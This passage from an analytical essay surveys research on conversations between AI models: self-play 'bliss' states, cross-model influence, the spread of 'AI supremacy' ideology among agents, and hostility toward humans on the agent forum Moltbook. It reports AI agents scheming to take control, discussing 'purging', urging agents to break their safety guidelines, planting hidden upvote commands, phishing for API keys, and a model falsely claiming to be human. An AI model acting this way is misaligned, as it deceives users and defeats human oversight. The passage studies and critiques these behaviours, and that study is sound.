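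Alexander thinks the leaning might arise because models simulate whole characters, so when trainers encourage one trait, others come with it. For example, Claude has a male name, but when users press it about its gender, it says it feels more female than male. Alexander attributes this to the stereotype of a helpful assistant as a woman. Similarly, he suggests that when Anthropic encouraged Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, the model settled on a character who was "kind of a hippie" and therefore liked to talk about consciousness and bliss.

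Bowman told Asterisk that this felt about right to him. He said models learn during post-training to make conversations warmer and more curious, and doing this 50 times in a row produces mantras and spiral emoji. Fish was more puzzled. He expected two copies to go to some extreme, but he didn't expect nearly all pairs to go to the same one. He wondered whether Claude had many leanings and this one was "subtly stronger than the rest".

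Judging by the toy numbers, a subtle advantage would not be enough by itself for one theme to take over almost every conversation. If one theme grows by 5% a turn and another by 3%, the first is less than twice as prominent as the second after 30 turns. To take over, a theme would need a much larger advantage or would have to crowd out the others. Crowding out is plausible, because a message made up entirely of thanks leaves its reader nothing else to respond to.

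Clara Collier, one of the magazine's interviewers, raised a different objection. She said that if each copy picks up and exaggerates what the other wrote, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it winds down. Bowman had described very long conversations that went from manic to peaceful to nearly empty, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation doesn't predict this, and said it also fails at an earlier stage. By that reasoning, two copies absorbed in the philosophy of consciousness should produce ever deeper philosophy, but they change to bliss and later to calm.

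Collier's objection counts against the simplest version of the account, in which one tendency grows without limit. It is consistent with a version in which different tendencies take over at different stages, and the 2026 comparison gives that version some support. Conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often dwindled to single emoji, although neither model went through the bliss stage. The winding down therefore seems separate from the bliss. A likely cause is that the copies have said goodbye but the program still requires another message, and each short reply gives the partner less to answer. Opus 4's silences may be the same dwindling, expressed in the language of meditation because the conversation was already about meditation.

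"The Void", an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, starts from the character that the model plays. Jake Eaton, the other interviewer at Asterisk, summarised its argument: developers train a language model to play a helpful AI, a character first invented as science fiction for safety research, but they never defined who this character is. The model has to fill the gap with patterns from human writing, whatever it picked up in post-training and its own guesses about what the character would be like.

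On this view, an open-ended prompt gives Claude very little guidance. Its character exists to help someone, and nobody needs help, so the model must guess what an AI would do with free time. It can draw on plenty of human writing about machines that wonder whether they are conscious. This explains how the conversations open better than it explains the Sanskrit, or why so many of Opus 4's conversations passed through the same stages in the same order when the character was supposedly undefined. The two accounts can both be partly right, since nostalgebraist's is about where a theme comes from and Alexander's is about how it grows. Alexander recommends nostalgebraist's as a good partial explanation.

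Bowman and Fish both found it useful, with reservations, to think of the model as playing a character. Bowman said he can watch a model change during training from something that plays whatever role it is given into something more coherent. Fish thought it depends on how stable the character is, particularly on whether a prompt can easily move the model into a different one.

### Bliss and apocalypse

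Bowman had tried something close to that. He knew the Infinite Backrooms style of conversation from the internet, and he told Asterisk that what he had seen was mostly "eschatological prophecy mixed with terminal aesthetic", that is, predictions of the end of the world laid out like commands on a computer screen. Little of it seemed blissful. He was looking for surprising behaviour, so he started a number of conversations with prompts in the hobbyists' style. They produced almost no prophecy but repeatedly ended up in the bliss state, which he had not been trying to produce.

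This suggests that the apocalyptic tone depended on quite specific prompting, while the newer models reached bliss with hardly any, as when two copies of Opus 4 thanked the universe. The prompt is therefore the first thing to check in a transcript where Claude foretells the end of the world.

The comparison is loose, though. Bowman wrote prompts that imitated the hobbyists' but did not copy them, and he ran them in Anthropic's testing software. He also worked mainly with the Claude 4 models, whereas Ayrey had used Claude 3 Opus. Any of these differences could explain why the prophecy did not appear. The two sets of conversations may also have been closer in tone than they looked, since many of Ayrey's turned spiritual too, and Bowman may have seen mainly the excerpts that people chose to share. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, a researcher would need to run Ayrey's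 original prompts and Anthropic's neutral ones on both Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4, many times each, and compare the endings.

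## Conversations between other models, in matched and mixed pairs

Anthropic tested only its own models, so its results don't show whether two copies of any language model would drift into bliss. In February 2026, the MATS researcher, supervised by Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, ran 30-turn conversations using models from about ten companies. Many of the models had their own characteristic ending, which was roughly the same for all five open seed prompts.

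### How the other models ended

When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they designed things. In one conversation they drew up a "Growth Contract", a career plan that required someone's job, field and constraints. Neither copy had a job, so each asked the other for the details until one picked engineering and proposed some projects. Given a seed prompt to talk about climbing, the copies began with training advice and moved on to why gyms grade the same difficulty differently. They then polished a sentence explaining this to strangers, and ended by sending "Grades are local" back and forth.

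xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast escalated instead. Its messages filled with capital letters, invented compound words and strings of physics terms until they stopped making sense. The researcher also had one copy of Grok play a human user, expecting this to keep the conversation normal. It worked for a few turns, while a bored office worker asked for help with a spreadsheet. Later messages were a shouted mixture of fantasy football, video-game bosses and sausage recipes.

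Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its copies questioned each other's candour, said goodbye and exchanged blank messages, much like the Claude models in Anthropic's tests.

Several open models, which anyone can download, mostly repeated themselves. One reader measured this by compressing the transcripts, since compression software replaces repeated passages with short references and so shrinks repetitive files more. Most files from the leading companies' newest models shrank by a factor of 9 to 15, but Llama 3.3 70B's shrank by a factor of 34 and Trinity Large's by a factor of 57. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself less than Llama 3.3 70B, so small model size doesn't explain the repetition.

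Some readers objected that the seed prompts sounded "hippie-ish" and might have invited spiritual talk. The prompts may have contributed, but GPT-5.2 received the same prompts and wrote procedures instead.

### What Olmo's training stages changed

Olmo's developer publishes versions of the model saved partway through post-training, so the researcher could run the same prompts on each. In the first stage, the model learns from example dialogues. After 1,000 training steps in this stage, the copies recited bullet points about being a helpful assistant and added a P.S., a P.P.S. and so on. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations got stuck repeating two messages word for word.

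In the next stage, the model learns to prefer the better of two answers. Its conversations in this stage included a programming tutorial and a fantasy story with an advancing plot. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for answers that pass a check. Early in this stage, the copies discussed gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations ended in short meditative messages. The finished models had no single typical ending.

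These versions come from two branches of the Olmo family, so they do not form one continuous series, and five conversations per version is very few. Still, the change from word-for-word loops to varied topics is too large to be chance. It suggests that post-training affects how a model's conversations develop, even when the model isn't trained to talk with itself.

The researcher tentatively theorizes that such an unusual situation weakens the assistant character, and the model falls back on plain text prediction, which is prone to repetition. This fits the early Olmo versions but fits GPT-5.2 less well, because GPT-5.2 is still behaving very much like an assistant when it asks for someone's job details and offers three project plans.

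### Remarks about humans in the transcripts

Nobody has published a count of remarks about humans in these conversations. The excerpts the researcher chose contain almost no opinions about people as a group. GPT-5.2 treats people as clients with problems to solve, and one copy of Opus 4.5 calls itself a tool most valuable when pointed at a problem.

Near the end of one conversation, a copy of Opus 4.5 announced that it had been the human all along, acting as a facilitator, and thanked its partner. wyatt_walls, who had also questioned which system prompt the Opus 4.5 runs used, noticed that the message began with the label that marks a human's turn in Claude's training format. The model probably thought the conversation was over and wrote what a human might say next. The researcher had seen this only once. When the researcher continued the conversation and asked whether it had been human,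 the model said yes, but it admitted to being Claude when told to answer directly.

*What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* describes a later experiment with Google's Gemma 4 in which the conversations depended heavily on the prompt. Open prompts led to long farewells whether or not the model could still refuse requests. A version that no longer refused produced schemes for taking control from people when the prompt suggested scheming and harm.

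### When the partner is a different model

The MATS researcher paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok, half expecting Grok to drive Claude mad. Instead, the two models invented "synchroil", the colour of two AIs recognising each other, and wrote a covenant and a ritual for it. They also wrote a message meant to bind "any intelligence" that read the transcript. Several turns later, Sonnet pointed out that they were stuck in a pattern and suggested stopping. Grok agreed, still in the language of the covenant, and the conversation dwindled to a few symbols.

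Both models seem to have contributed here, since escalation is typical of Grok and commenting on the conversation is typical of Claude. One reader reported a clearer case of a partner's influence. Two plain copies of GPT-4o had produced a dull plan for consulting teachers and parents about AI in schools. When the reader paired plain GPT-4o with a mystical character called Fi, GPT-4o answered in Fi's style and wrote about breath, stillness and sanctuary.

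Single conversations like these can't show how strong the influence usually is. In June 2026, Ko and Geiping measured it across many debates on 20 topics, ranging from the death penalty and corporate tax to zoos and Pokémon GO. Each 20-turn debate opened with a neutral remark that mentioned both sides, and the two models then argued opposite sides. As a baseline for debates between different models (mixed-play), they used debates between copies of the same model (self-play).

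Ko and Geiping treated a model's last message as its ending. To compare endings, they used software that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers and gives similar lists to messages with similar content and wording. They subtracted the average for each topic so that two messages would not count as similar merely because both were about zoos.

Their first measure, pair contraction, is one minus the ratio of the two models' final distance in mixed-play to their distance in self-play:

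contraction = 1 − (distance in mixed-play ÷ distance in self-play)

Suppose two models end 10 units apart when each talks to its own copy, and 6 units apart when they talk to each other. The contraction is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, or 40%. A contraction of zero means they end equally far apart in both cases, and a negative value means they end further apart when they talk to each other.

Contraction doesn't show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping drew a line from model A's self-play ending to model B's and measured how far along it A's ending had moved in mixed-play. If *a* and *b* are the two self-play endings and *m* is A's ending in mixed-play, the partner's pull on A is

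pull = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) ÷ |*b* − *a*|²

In the example, A is at 0 and B is at 10. If A ends at 3 and B at 9 after talking to each other, they are 6 apart. B's pull on A is 3/10 = 0.3 and A's pull on B is 1/10 = 0.1, so B's pull is stronger by 0.2.

Across 17 pairings, the distance between the two models shrank by 23.6% on average, so they usually ended closer together but still well apart. The distance shrank most, by 68.0%, between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI. It grew by 1.3% between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

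| Model | Average pull from partners | Number of different partners | Spread of its self-play endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 5 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 5 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 6 | 0.143 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 5 | 0.312 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 5 | 0.072 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 5 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 1 | 0.384 |

Claude Haiku moved the least and had the strongest pull on its partners. Its pull on Nemotron exceeded Nemotron's pull on it by 0.538, and the gaps with GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash were almost as large. The gap was small only with Qwen 3.5, at 0.042, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, a model from the same company, and may simply have been easy for that partner to pull.

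Ko and Geiping report seven models in their abstract but list ten in their method section. The seven are probably those that debated other models. The list includes two versions each of Gemini and Qwen, which the main results show as one entry each, leaving eight models. One of these, Claude Opus, took part only in self-play.

### How far to trust the measures

The pull scores probably overstate the partner's influence somewhat. A model's ending varies by chance from one run to the next. If its self-play ending happened to land far out on the map, the next run would probably land nearer the middle, and the partner's ending usually lies in that direction. That shift would count as pull even if the partner had no effect. Ko and Geiping checked how much sideways movement to expect from ordinary variation, but not how much movement towards the partner to expect.

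The problem is worst for models whose endings vary most, and the two models with the highest pull scores, GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron, also had the most varied endings. Claude Haiku's endings were fairly varied too, but it had the lowest pull score, so its resistance looks real.

Contraction avoids this problem, but it compares two mixed-play endings from the same conversation with self-play endings from separate ones. Two models that have just discussed the same example will share some wording even if neither has changed its habits.

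Ko and Geiping also conclude that each model's self-play endings occupy a distinct region. They divided the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's endings. All eight scores fell between 1.50 and 4.08, and they took scores above one as evidence of separation. But this score can never fall below one, because the squared distances between two groups of points already include the spread within each group.

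Another score in their appendix leaves out that built-in one. That score was below 1 for Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus, which means that the nearest other model's endings were closer, on average, to the centre of each model's region than the model's own endings were. The regions therefore overlap a good deal. A standard measure of how well the endings group by model was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is weak but better than chance.

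In an ablation, Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral "discussants". The models still drifted towards different endings, so the assigned conflict had not created the differences between them. However, the ablation covered only self-play, so the evidence that one model pulls another comes entirely from debates in which each had been given a side.

### Which habits passed from one model to another

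Ko and Geiping also had another language model score the messages for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners picked up the habit. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. Haiku's partners also became more likely to mention being AIs.

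The models also flattered each other. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite began with mild agreement and appreciation, GPT-4o mini praised it in return, and by the end they were repeatedly calling each other's commitment inspiring.

Models were slightly more negative when paired with Grok, the most negative model. Their negativity scores were 0.07 higher than in self-play, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they agreed less. But overall, the debates became friendlier as they went on, even though the system prompts had put the models on opposite sides. Average negativity fell from 0.31 in the first few turns to 0.13 in the last few, and agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69.

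The models' opinions changed less predictably than their style, and a model could adopt its partner's style without adopting its opinion. After every turn, each model rated statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept its strongly supportive view.

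### Whether hostility to humans spreads

The debates show that models take on a partner's style and sometimes its position on ordinary policy questions, but none of the 20 topics was about humanity or AI. A model that copies its partner's compliments in a debate about school uniforms might still reject a partner's claim that humans are obsolete.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested something much closer to that claim. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, had six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns. Five had ordinary instructions, but the sixth had a system prompt telling it to hold and spread an ideology. The ideologies included a love of whales and "AI supremacy", which calls for AI systems to be liberated and to dominate humans.

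Each agent kept a memory file. At the end, a separate model read these files and counted an agent as converted only if its notes clearly argued for the ideology. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideologies generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Haiku rejected AI supremacy but enthusiastically took up whale welfare, so its resistance depended on the content of the ideology.

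Some converted Gemini agents stopped coding and wrote manifestos, and some discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to send a command to the cloud service it was running on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then let agents meet in pairs, one after another, keeping only their saved files between meetings. The ideology often changed as agents retold it. In one chain, a message about the superiority of artificial minds turned into a note about waiting for humans to decide what the agents should do. Some versions kept their meaning over many meetings. None of the harmful ideologies spread between copies of Claude Haiku. In related tests where the message asked agents to carry out an action, a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's system prompt stopped nearly all spread.

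So hostility to humans can pass between some models, at least when one agent is told to preach it. The researchers had also refined the messages over many attempts, mainly against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent that makes a single hostile remark in passing would probably persuade fewer others. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet might resist less if the messages were refined against them.

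A malicious partner can also change a model's answers without preaching. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents talk and then choose, over five rounds, whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about its character before and after. When all three players had the same ordinary system prompt, Llama 3.3's score for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people, rose by 6 points out of 100. When one partner was malicious and the other was kind, it rose by 36. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 14 points in the first case and 25 in the second. The score of OpenAI's gpt-oss hardly changed, and Qwen2.5's fell in both cases. The questions measured general traits, not what the models thought of humanity.

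In larger groups, a majority can sway agents even without arguments. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly took one agent from a group of 50, showed it which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked it to choose. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, evenly split groups settled on gender self-identification over classification by biological sex, but when 45 of the 50 agents began with the opposite view, almost every group kept that view. Groups of the same model always ended up favouring renewable energy, even when most agents began in favour of fossil fuels. A hostile majority could therefore keep a group hostile only if the model's own leaning against hostility were fairly weak, which would have to be measured for each model.

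Agents outside the laboratory do make hostile comments about people. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) lists "Humans" among the most toxic topics on Chirper.ai, a social network for agents. But none of these experiments tested whether two models become more hostile to humans as they talk when neither has been told to persuade the other. Ko and Geiping's method could test this if the debates were about people and the researchers compared each model's answers after talking to a different model with its answers after talking to a copy of itself.

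## What Moltbook agents posted about humans, and how often it was hostile

Many of the hostile remarks that made news came from Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit that Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Agents post in sub-forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. People may read everything, but under the site's rules they may post only through an agent.

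### How an agent posts

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that an operator installs on a computer and connects to a language model. OpenClaw gives the model access to the operating system, the command line and the browser (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Humans welcome to observe*). To put an agent on Moltbook, the operator directs it to the skill file, a page of instructions on the site. The agent follows them to open an account and gets a key, a secret code that it includes in later commands. The skill file allows one post every 30 minutes, but some accounts posted far faster.

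From then on, the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes to four hours. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw then assembles a new context window, which includes general instructions, the persona file and notes from earlier sessions. It also downloads Moltbook's current advice to agents, which includes "upvote generously" and "leave thoughtful comments". The agent then browses posts and replies to some of them. In the agent that Dube and colleagues inspected, the fixed material came to about 25,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the model's input.

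That agent's persona file included the lines "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone". Lines like these encourage an agent to write about itself, even before it has read any posts, but they don't encourage it to attack people. The site also advises agents to be polite. But operators can rewrite the persona file or write posts themselves.

### How big the site was, and is

Jiang and colleagues counted 39 posts on Moltbook on 28 January and 37,420 on 31 January. Daily posts peaked at 44,566 on 7 February and then fell sharply, according to Dube and colleagues.

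The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many took part. The site listed more than 2.6 million by 12 February, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. But Dube and colleagues found only 47,379 agents posting or commenting in the 100 largest submolts during the first 23 days, and 1% of those agents produced 76% of the activity.

The site was still busy in spring, though with fewer authors. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, collected 202,213 posts by 3,479 authors from 19 April to 3 May, or about 13,500 posts a day. The busiest author averaged one post every 3.4 minutes over those 15 days.

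Meta, the company behind Facebook, appears to own Moltbook now, though the evidence here is thin. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), an October listing for a rival site, puts Meta's name in brackets after Moltbook's in its title.

### From "total purge" to "my human"

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) reports that an agent named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called for the "total deletion" of human influence. Another widely read post, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", urged agents to question and break their safety guidelines. Its author, EnronEnjoyer, was one of the most active accounts on the site, with 47 posts and about 26,000 comments in nine days.

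These posts call for different things. The "purge" post calls for an end to human influence, while "Awakening Code" urges agents to stop following rules that people gave them. "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", which Jiang and colleagues use as an example of anti-human rhetoric, rejects the idea that agents are tools and calls on them to mobilise. It also promotes a cryptocurrency called $SHIPYARD, so one researcher might classify a post like this as anti-human and another as an advertisement with a rebellious slogan.

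Some agents announced states of their own, such as the Claw Republic, and founded religions. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets and a lobster god, and described consciousness as "molting". Founding a state or religion for agents sets them apart from people, but it isn't necessarily hostile. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes an early example of this separation: "this is a space FOR agents. Not agents performing for humans."

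Complaints about owners were often about dependence. One agent quoted by Li and colleagues wanted to be the first to pay its own server bills. Another said it had become "chii", "Not because my human named me—because I chose who to become." *When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, describes a complaint used as bait. The post was titled "My human shares API keys all the time?!" and asked other agents for their API keys, which are passwords that programs use.

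Agents commonly called their operators "my human", and many posts that used the phrase were friendly. A new agent called Minou wrote that its human, Magnus, "gave me a name, set me loose". Another wrote, "My human gives me AUTONOMY". One agent asked for upvotes so it could use the fees from a crypto token "to buy my human a girlfriend".

Talk of autonomy was not always rebellious, either. In a post that Jiang and colleagues give as an example of safe content, an agent wrote late at night that its human was asleep while it was awake, "researching, building", and called this autonomy. Wanting to work unsupervised is very different from wanting people gone, but a search for the word "autonomy" would find posts about both.

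Other agents made fun of the grand announcements. An account named KingMolt declared itself ruler of the site and demanded upvotes as pledges of loyalty. One agent mocked it for acting "like this is game of thrones and not a website for robots". The "Church of MEOWL" joked about a robot uprising: "When Skynet rises, holders shall be spared." Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the holders are presumably people or agents who buy the church's coin.

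### Friendly and hostile posts by keyword

Screenshots can't show how common each kind of post was. Zhang and colleagues' count addresses this most directly. They searched an archive of 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February for keywords in ten categories, including "pro-human" and "anti-human".

They found 13,644 pro-human posts, or 9.92%, and 646 anti-human posts, or 0.47%. Friendly posts therefore outnumbered hostile ones by about 21 to 1.

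About nine in ten posts had neither label. The share was 89.6% (123,195 posts) if no post had both labels, and 90.1% if every anti-human post also contained a pro-human keyword. When posts used words from either list, the words were usually friendly, but agents mostly wrote about something else, so the count does not show that they were overwhelmingly fond of people.

Dube and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They grouped posts by topic, left out spam and filler, and sorted the topics by whom or what they were about. They found that 62.9% of posts were about outside subjects such as technology and finance, and 21.3% were agents writing about themselves. The remaining 16% or so were about people or relations between people and AI.

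Keywords are a crude way to detect an opinion because they can match posts that aren't hostile. A search for "humans are obsolete" would find a post joking that humans are obsolete "except for the one who plugs me in", and another that quotes the claim from a manifesto in order to argue with it. A looser search for "humans" near "obsolete" would also find a post that says "Humans are not obsolete." Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the anti-human posts were often satirical.

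Keyword searches also miss hostile posts. The title "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" doesn't mention people, and an agent could call its makers a dying species for several paragraphs without using a listed phrase. The count of friendly posts has the same weaknesses. A post that begins by praising "my human" and ends by asking for passwords could count as pro-human.

These errors would have to be very large to reverse the result. If the keywords caught only half of the hostile posts, the real number would be 1,292, or 0.94%, and friendly posts would still outnumber them by more than 10 to 1. Assuming the friendly count is right, hostile posts would match it only if the search had missed about 95% of them. The exact ratio of 21 to 1 is less reliable, because adding a few common phrases to either list could change it a lot.

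The same paper suggests that the count depends on the words searched for. Zhang and colleagues also ran a narrower search for seven kinds of attack, including anti-human rhetoric, and found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. Three other kinds made up 97.1% of these, so anti-human rhetoric can account for at most 2.9%, or about 460. That is fewer than the 646 anti-human posts from the broader search, even though the narrower one also covered 345,580 comments. One reason may be how Zhang and colleagues classified the attacks. For example, they put "Awakening Code" under social engineering (an attempt to manipulate its readers) rather than anti-human rhetoric.

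### One slogan, more than 5,000 times

On 31 January, two accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 5,295 nearly identical posts that read in part, "AI Agents United – No more humans". 10a Labs found that 4,999 of them appeared within one minute, at 16:06 UTC, and concluded that one operator probably controlled both accounts.

This one flood contains eight copies of the slogan for every anti-human post in the keyword count. Either Zhang and colleagues' archive does not contain the flood, or their keywords did not include "No more humans". The first is more likely, because the largest set of identical posts they found in the archive had 2,411 copies and was about minting a crypto token.

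Including the flood would raise the anti-human total from 646 to 5,941, or about 4.2% of posts, and lower the ratio of friendly to hostile posts from 21:1 to about 2.3:1, with no change in what the other agents posted. It makes more sense to count the flood as one message from two accounts when estimating what agents tend to say, but all 5,295 posts matter when describing what a visitor to the site would have seen that afternoon.

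The flood is also important for reading the figures from Jiang and colleagues. They had GPT-5.2 read 44,376 posts from before 1 February and give each one of five labels:

- safe (73.01%)
- edgy, such as irony or mild provocation (8.41%)
- toxic, such as insults or hate speech (10.44%)
- manipulative (6.71%)
- malicious, such as scams (1.43%)

The "manipulative" category includes anti-human rhetoric, but also flattery meant to win someone over, appeals to fear, attempts to exclude others and demands for obedience, so 6.71% is not the share of anti-human posts. It isn't a reliable upper limit either, because the model could have labelled an anti-human insult as toxic or a joke about the end of humanity as edgy.

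Part of the manipulative class probably had nothing to do with humanity. The same two accounts also published 1,884 posts that began with "Hello all! happy to be here" and contained hidden commands telling other agents to upvote and follow. Jiang and colleagues found that the words most typical of manipulative posts included "happy", "upvote" and a piece of code, "this_post_id". If the model labelled all the greeting posts manipulative, they would make up 63% of the class.

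The toxic class has a similar problem. Of the 4,634 posts the model labelled toxic over the five days, 3,987 came from the hour beginning at 16:00 UTC on 31 January, which includes the minute of the great flood. The table shows what remains without that hour. Jiang and colleagues report 4,995 harmful posts for the hour, or 66.71% of its posts, which implies a total of about 7,490.

| Label | All posts | That hour | All other hours |
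|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or edgy | 36,132 (81.4%) | about 2,490 | about 33,640 (91.2%) |
| Toxic | 4,634 (10.4%) | 3,987 | 647 (1.8%) |
| Manipulative | 2,977 (6.7%) | 975 | 2,002 (5.4%) |
| Malicious | 633 (1.4%) | 33 | 600 (1.6%) |

Outside that hour, fewer than one post in 50 was toxic. Some of those posts targeted other agents, like the one mocking KingMolt that Jiang and colleagues give as their example of a toxic post.

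The manifesto "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" appeared at 15:13, less than an hour before the peak, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that such rhetoric may have contributed to the surge in harmful posts. The timing would look the same if someone had run a script at 16:06. A script would also explain far more of the peak than the manifesto would, since nearly 5,000 copies of one slogan appeared in a minute.

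### How reliable the labels are

Jiang and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of two human annotators on 381 posts and found that 91.86% matched. That is good overall, but the model could mislabel many anti-human posts and still score above 90%, because most posts are plainly harmless. If 6.71% of posts are manipulative, a random sample of 381 would contain only about 26 of them, and only some of those would be about people.

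The annotators also found the task difficult. When they rated how harmful the first 100 posts were, their agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed the cases and rewrote the guidelines, agreement rose to between 0.71 and 0.75.

10a Labs used nearly the same definitions on a larger set of 228,684 posts, made up to 13 February. It labelled 81.72% benign, 3.70% toxic, 12.88% manipulative and 1.48% malicious. The manipulative share was almost twice what Jiang and colleagues found. Posts may have become more manipulative in February, but the firm also used its own prompts and warned that its manipulative class might be too broad. When its experts reviewed about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model's labels most often on that class.

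10a Labs sorted 4,943 much-discussed posts by theme. Of these, 20 (0.4%) were about "Humanity's Extinction and AI Control", 51 were about emotional bonds between AI and humans, and 25 were about working together and the future. The 0.4% is close to the 0.47% from the keyword count, but the comparison is rough because the extinction theme also includes posts that argue against extinction.

### Calm, cheerful and afraid

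Several teams measured the tone of posts, which is easier than measuring opinions. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran two classifiers on about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. The first classed 66.6% as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative. The second labelled each post with the strongest of 28 emotions. Apart from neutral, the most common label was curiosity, at 10.4%. Only 63 posts, or 0.03%, were labelled as anger, and 258 as fear.

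A post can be hostile without sounding angry. "Humans had a good run, and it is time for an orderly transition" is calm, even kind, but it calls for people to give way, while an agent's fury about a broken login page isn't hostility toward humanity. The 0.03% figure therefore shows that agents rarely ranted, which fits the politeness that developers train into their models, but it is weak evidence of how often they were against people.

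Estimates of anger also vary with the classifier. Li and colleagues found that anger was the main emotion in 1.59% of about 106,000 English posts, more than 50 times the share in the Moltbook Files. Their classifier had only seven labels, including neutral, so it could label a post as anger when the larger classifier would label it "annoyance" or "disapproval". The two sets of posts also differ, but both come from the site's first two weeks, so the choice of classifier is the more likely reason for the gap.

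Li and colleagues measured tone separately for each theme. About 5.4% of the posts were about helping people, and of these, 52.8% were positive and 7.6% negative. Posts about consciousness and identity made up 30.9% of the total, and of these, 13.8% were positive and 10.8% negative. Agents therefore sounded happier when writing about helping people than when writing about themselves. Some of that positive tone is conventional, since a phrase such as "happy to help" scores as positive whatever the agent writes next.

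Dube and colleagues found that fear was the most common emotion on the site after neutral, accounting for 42.6% of the posts and comments that expressed any emotion. With spam and filler removed, it fell to 25.3%, behind joy. The researchers then read about 210 of the remaining fearful posts to see what the fear was about. The largest group, 19.5%, expressed anxiety about the agent's own existence, such as losing its memory between sessions. Only 6.2% concerned a concrete technical risk. The researchers trace the existential anxiety to persona files, which describe the agent as waking up "fresh" each session with files as its memory. The models can also draw on the large amount of human writing about death and forgetting in their training data.

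Zhang and colleagues report that average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 in 48 hours as the site grew. A score near zero is neutral. Introductions full of exclamation marks made up much of the early site, and adding crypto commands and technical posts would lower the average even if no agents became hostile.

### Compared with people, and with Chirper.ai

Agents on Moltbook were less abusive than people on Reddit, at least by one automated measure. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, November 2026) used Detoxify, a program that scores how toxic text seems from 0 to 1. The average was 0.013 in Moltbook discussions and 0.108 in human ones, about eight times as high. AI agents given the writing styles of real Reddit users scored 0.035, so imitating people's style reproduced only part of their toxicity.

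The comparison used 12,701 comments from 485 Moltbook threads and 48,315 comments from 120 Reddit threads. The researchers sorted both sets into four broad areas, such as gaming and relationships, but did not match the threads by subject. Within the same area, people argued about particular games, films and partners, while agents often turned the discussion to AI identity. If people swore more, this difference in subject may well be part of the reason.

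Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of Moltbook comments as greetings, promotion or stock replies, which would lower the average toxicity score without making the remaining comments any friendlier. Detoxify also mainly detects abusive language, so a polite argument for replacing humanity could score lower than an affectionate message with a swear word in it.

The recent paper by Chakraborty and colleagues takes its Moltbook comments from an existing collection that covers 27 January to 9 February, so the 0.013 figure describes the site's first two weeks.

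A study of Chirper.ai, an earlier agent network, listed "Humans" among the most toxic topics, but that ranking doesn't measure how common toxic posts about humans were. A topic can be very toxic even if agents rarely write about it. If 1% of posts were about humans and 30% of those were toxic, toxic posts about humans would be 0.3% of the total.

Moltbook shows the same pattern with politics. Jiang and colleagues found that only 39.7% of political posts were safe, compared with 93.1% of posts about technology, but politics made up just 1.4% of the site. Ranking Moltbook's topics by toxicity would make the site look much more hostile than counting all its posts. The Chirper.ai ranking and the Moltbook counts are compatible because agents on both sites could have written about people rarely, but harshly when they did.

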